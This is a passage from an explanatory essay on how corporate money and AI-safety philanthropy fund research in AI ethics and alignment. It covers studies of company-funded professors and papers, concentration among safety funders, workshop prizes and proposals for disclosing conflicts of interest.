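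They also looked up who organized NeurIPS workshops on ethics and fairness between 2015 and 2019. All but one of the workshops had an organizer with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance, whose organizers included the heads of AI at four big banks. Facebook was the sole sponsor of a workshop on "Responsible and Reproducible AI".

Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from these companies.

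| Professors | Had company funding | Had none | Unknown | Share with company funding, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The paper emphasizes that 58 percent of professors who write about ethics had company funding, but the figure is the same for AI professors in general. Companies may simply have been funding AI researchers, some of whom also wrote about ethics. The funding of 16 ethics professors was unclear, so the true share could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent. When past jobs and support during graduate school are also counted, the share rises to 32 of the 33 professors whose history could be established.

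None of this shows that the money changed anyone's conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant it to. They think funding can influence research even when the funder does not intend it, because researchers who need money will choose questions that a funder is likely to approve of. They also concede the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, since people generally believe technology companies have done more good than harm.

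Later research suggests that company money has become more important. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, found that company-funded papers attract more citations, increasingly cite one another, and get more engagement from top conferences than other papers do. The higher citation counts may arise because companies choose stronger researchers to fund. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), company laboratories had published 1,527 papers on generative AI, which drew 119,845 citations, or about 78 per paper. Academic institutions had published 3,578, which drew 78,858 citations, or about 22 per paper.

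Companies also favor some of the same topics as safety philanthropists. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that corporate safety research concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, with less attention to problems such as bias in deployed models. This makes Gebru's causal claim harder to test, because if academics have moved from bias to alignment since 2022, they may have been following company jobs and computing power more than philanthropic grants.

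### Is safety philanthropy a separate problem?

Unlike a company, which may lose money if research leads to regulation, a philanthropic safety funder has no product to sell and gains nothing directly from a paper on Trojans. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on expert interviews, describes nonprofits as possible neutral intermediaries that could protect research from commercial influence.

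Some safety donors also had money in AI companies. Gebru pointed out that Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn all invested in Anthropic, so a paper that made Anthropic's approach look good could in principle have benefited them. There is no sign that these investments affected the workshop's awards, but a funder's nonprofit status does not rule out a financial interest.

Safety funders can also be more specific than companies about what they want authors to write. None of the company sponsorships that Abdalla and Abdalla describe paid researchers to make a particular argument in their papers. The analysis prize came close to doing so, although authors could choose their own conclusions and the organizers published the requirement in advance. A company that offered $50,000 at NeurIPS for appendices on how research could help its industry would probably face sharp questions, even if it accepted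 critical answers. The best-paper awards are much easier to defend because they were for good work across four broad areas.

Another concern is how few safety funders there are. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. An alignment researcher who loses the support of the largest safety funder may have few alternatives, whereas an author who annoys one technology company can apply to another. Transformer also reports that funders and researchers often live and work close together, and warns that a few ideas can come to dominate the field as a result. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so its publication is some evidence that grantees can criticize the field Coefficient Giving funds.

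Workshop prizes partly remedy this isolation. Krueger has asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoid mainstream venues, and they tend to reply that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, or that they don't know how to write machine learning papers. A prize gives these researchers a reason to submit their work to reviewers they have never met. Grants for programs within the safety community may not do this. *Studying People to Study AI* describes safety fellowships as an effective way to train junior researchers, but says they reflect the field's narrow range of methods.

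Critics of both kinds of money want more disclosure. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had seen people on the community's forums suggest not mentioning a project's connection to effective altruism. The organizers of the 2022 workshop, however, openly asked for work on existential risk and, according to Gebru, advertised their sponsor. Companies and academics have also failed to disclose ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen authors on an AI policy paper had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies.

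*Studying People to Study AI* suggests that conferences require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. A workshop could easily go a little further and use its call for papers to name the sponsor, the judges and anyone who helped write the criteria. Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough, and argue that people who study technology's effects on society should be financially independent of the companies involved. The same rule would be hard to apply to safety philanthropy. Transformer reports that federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment. An academic who turned down a safety funder might therefore have to ask an AI company instead.
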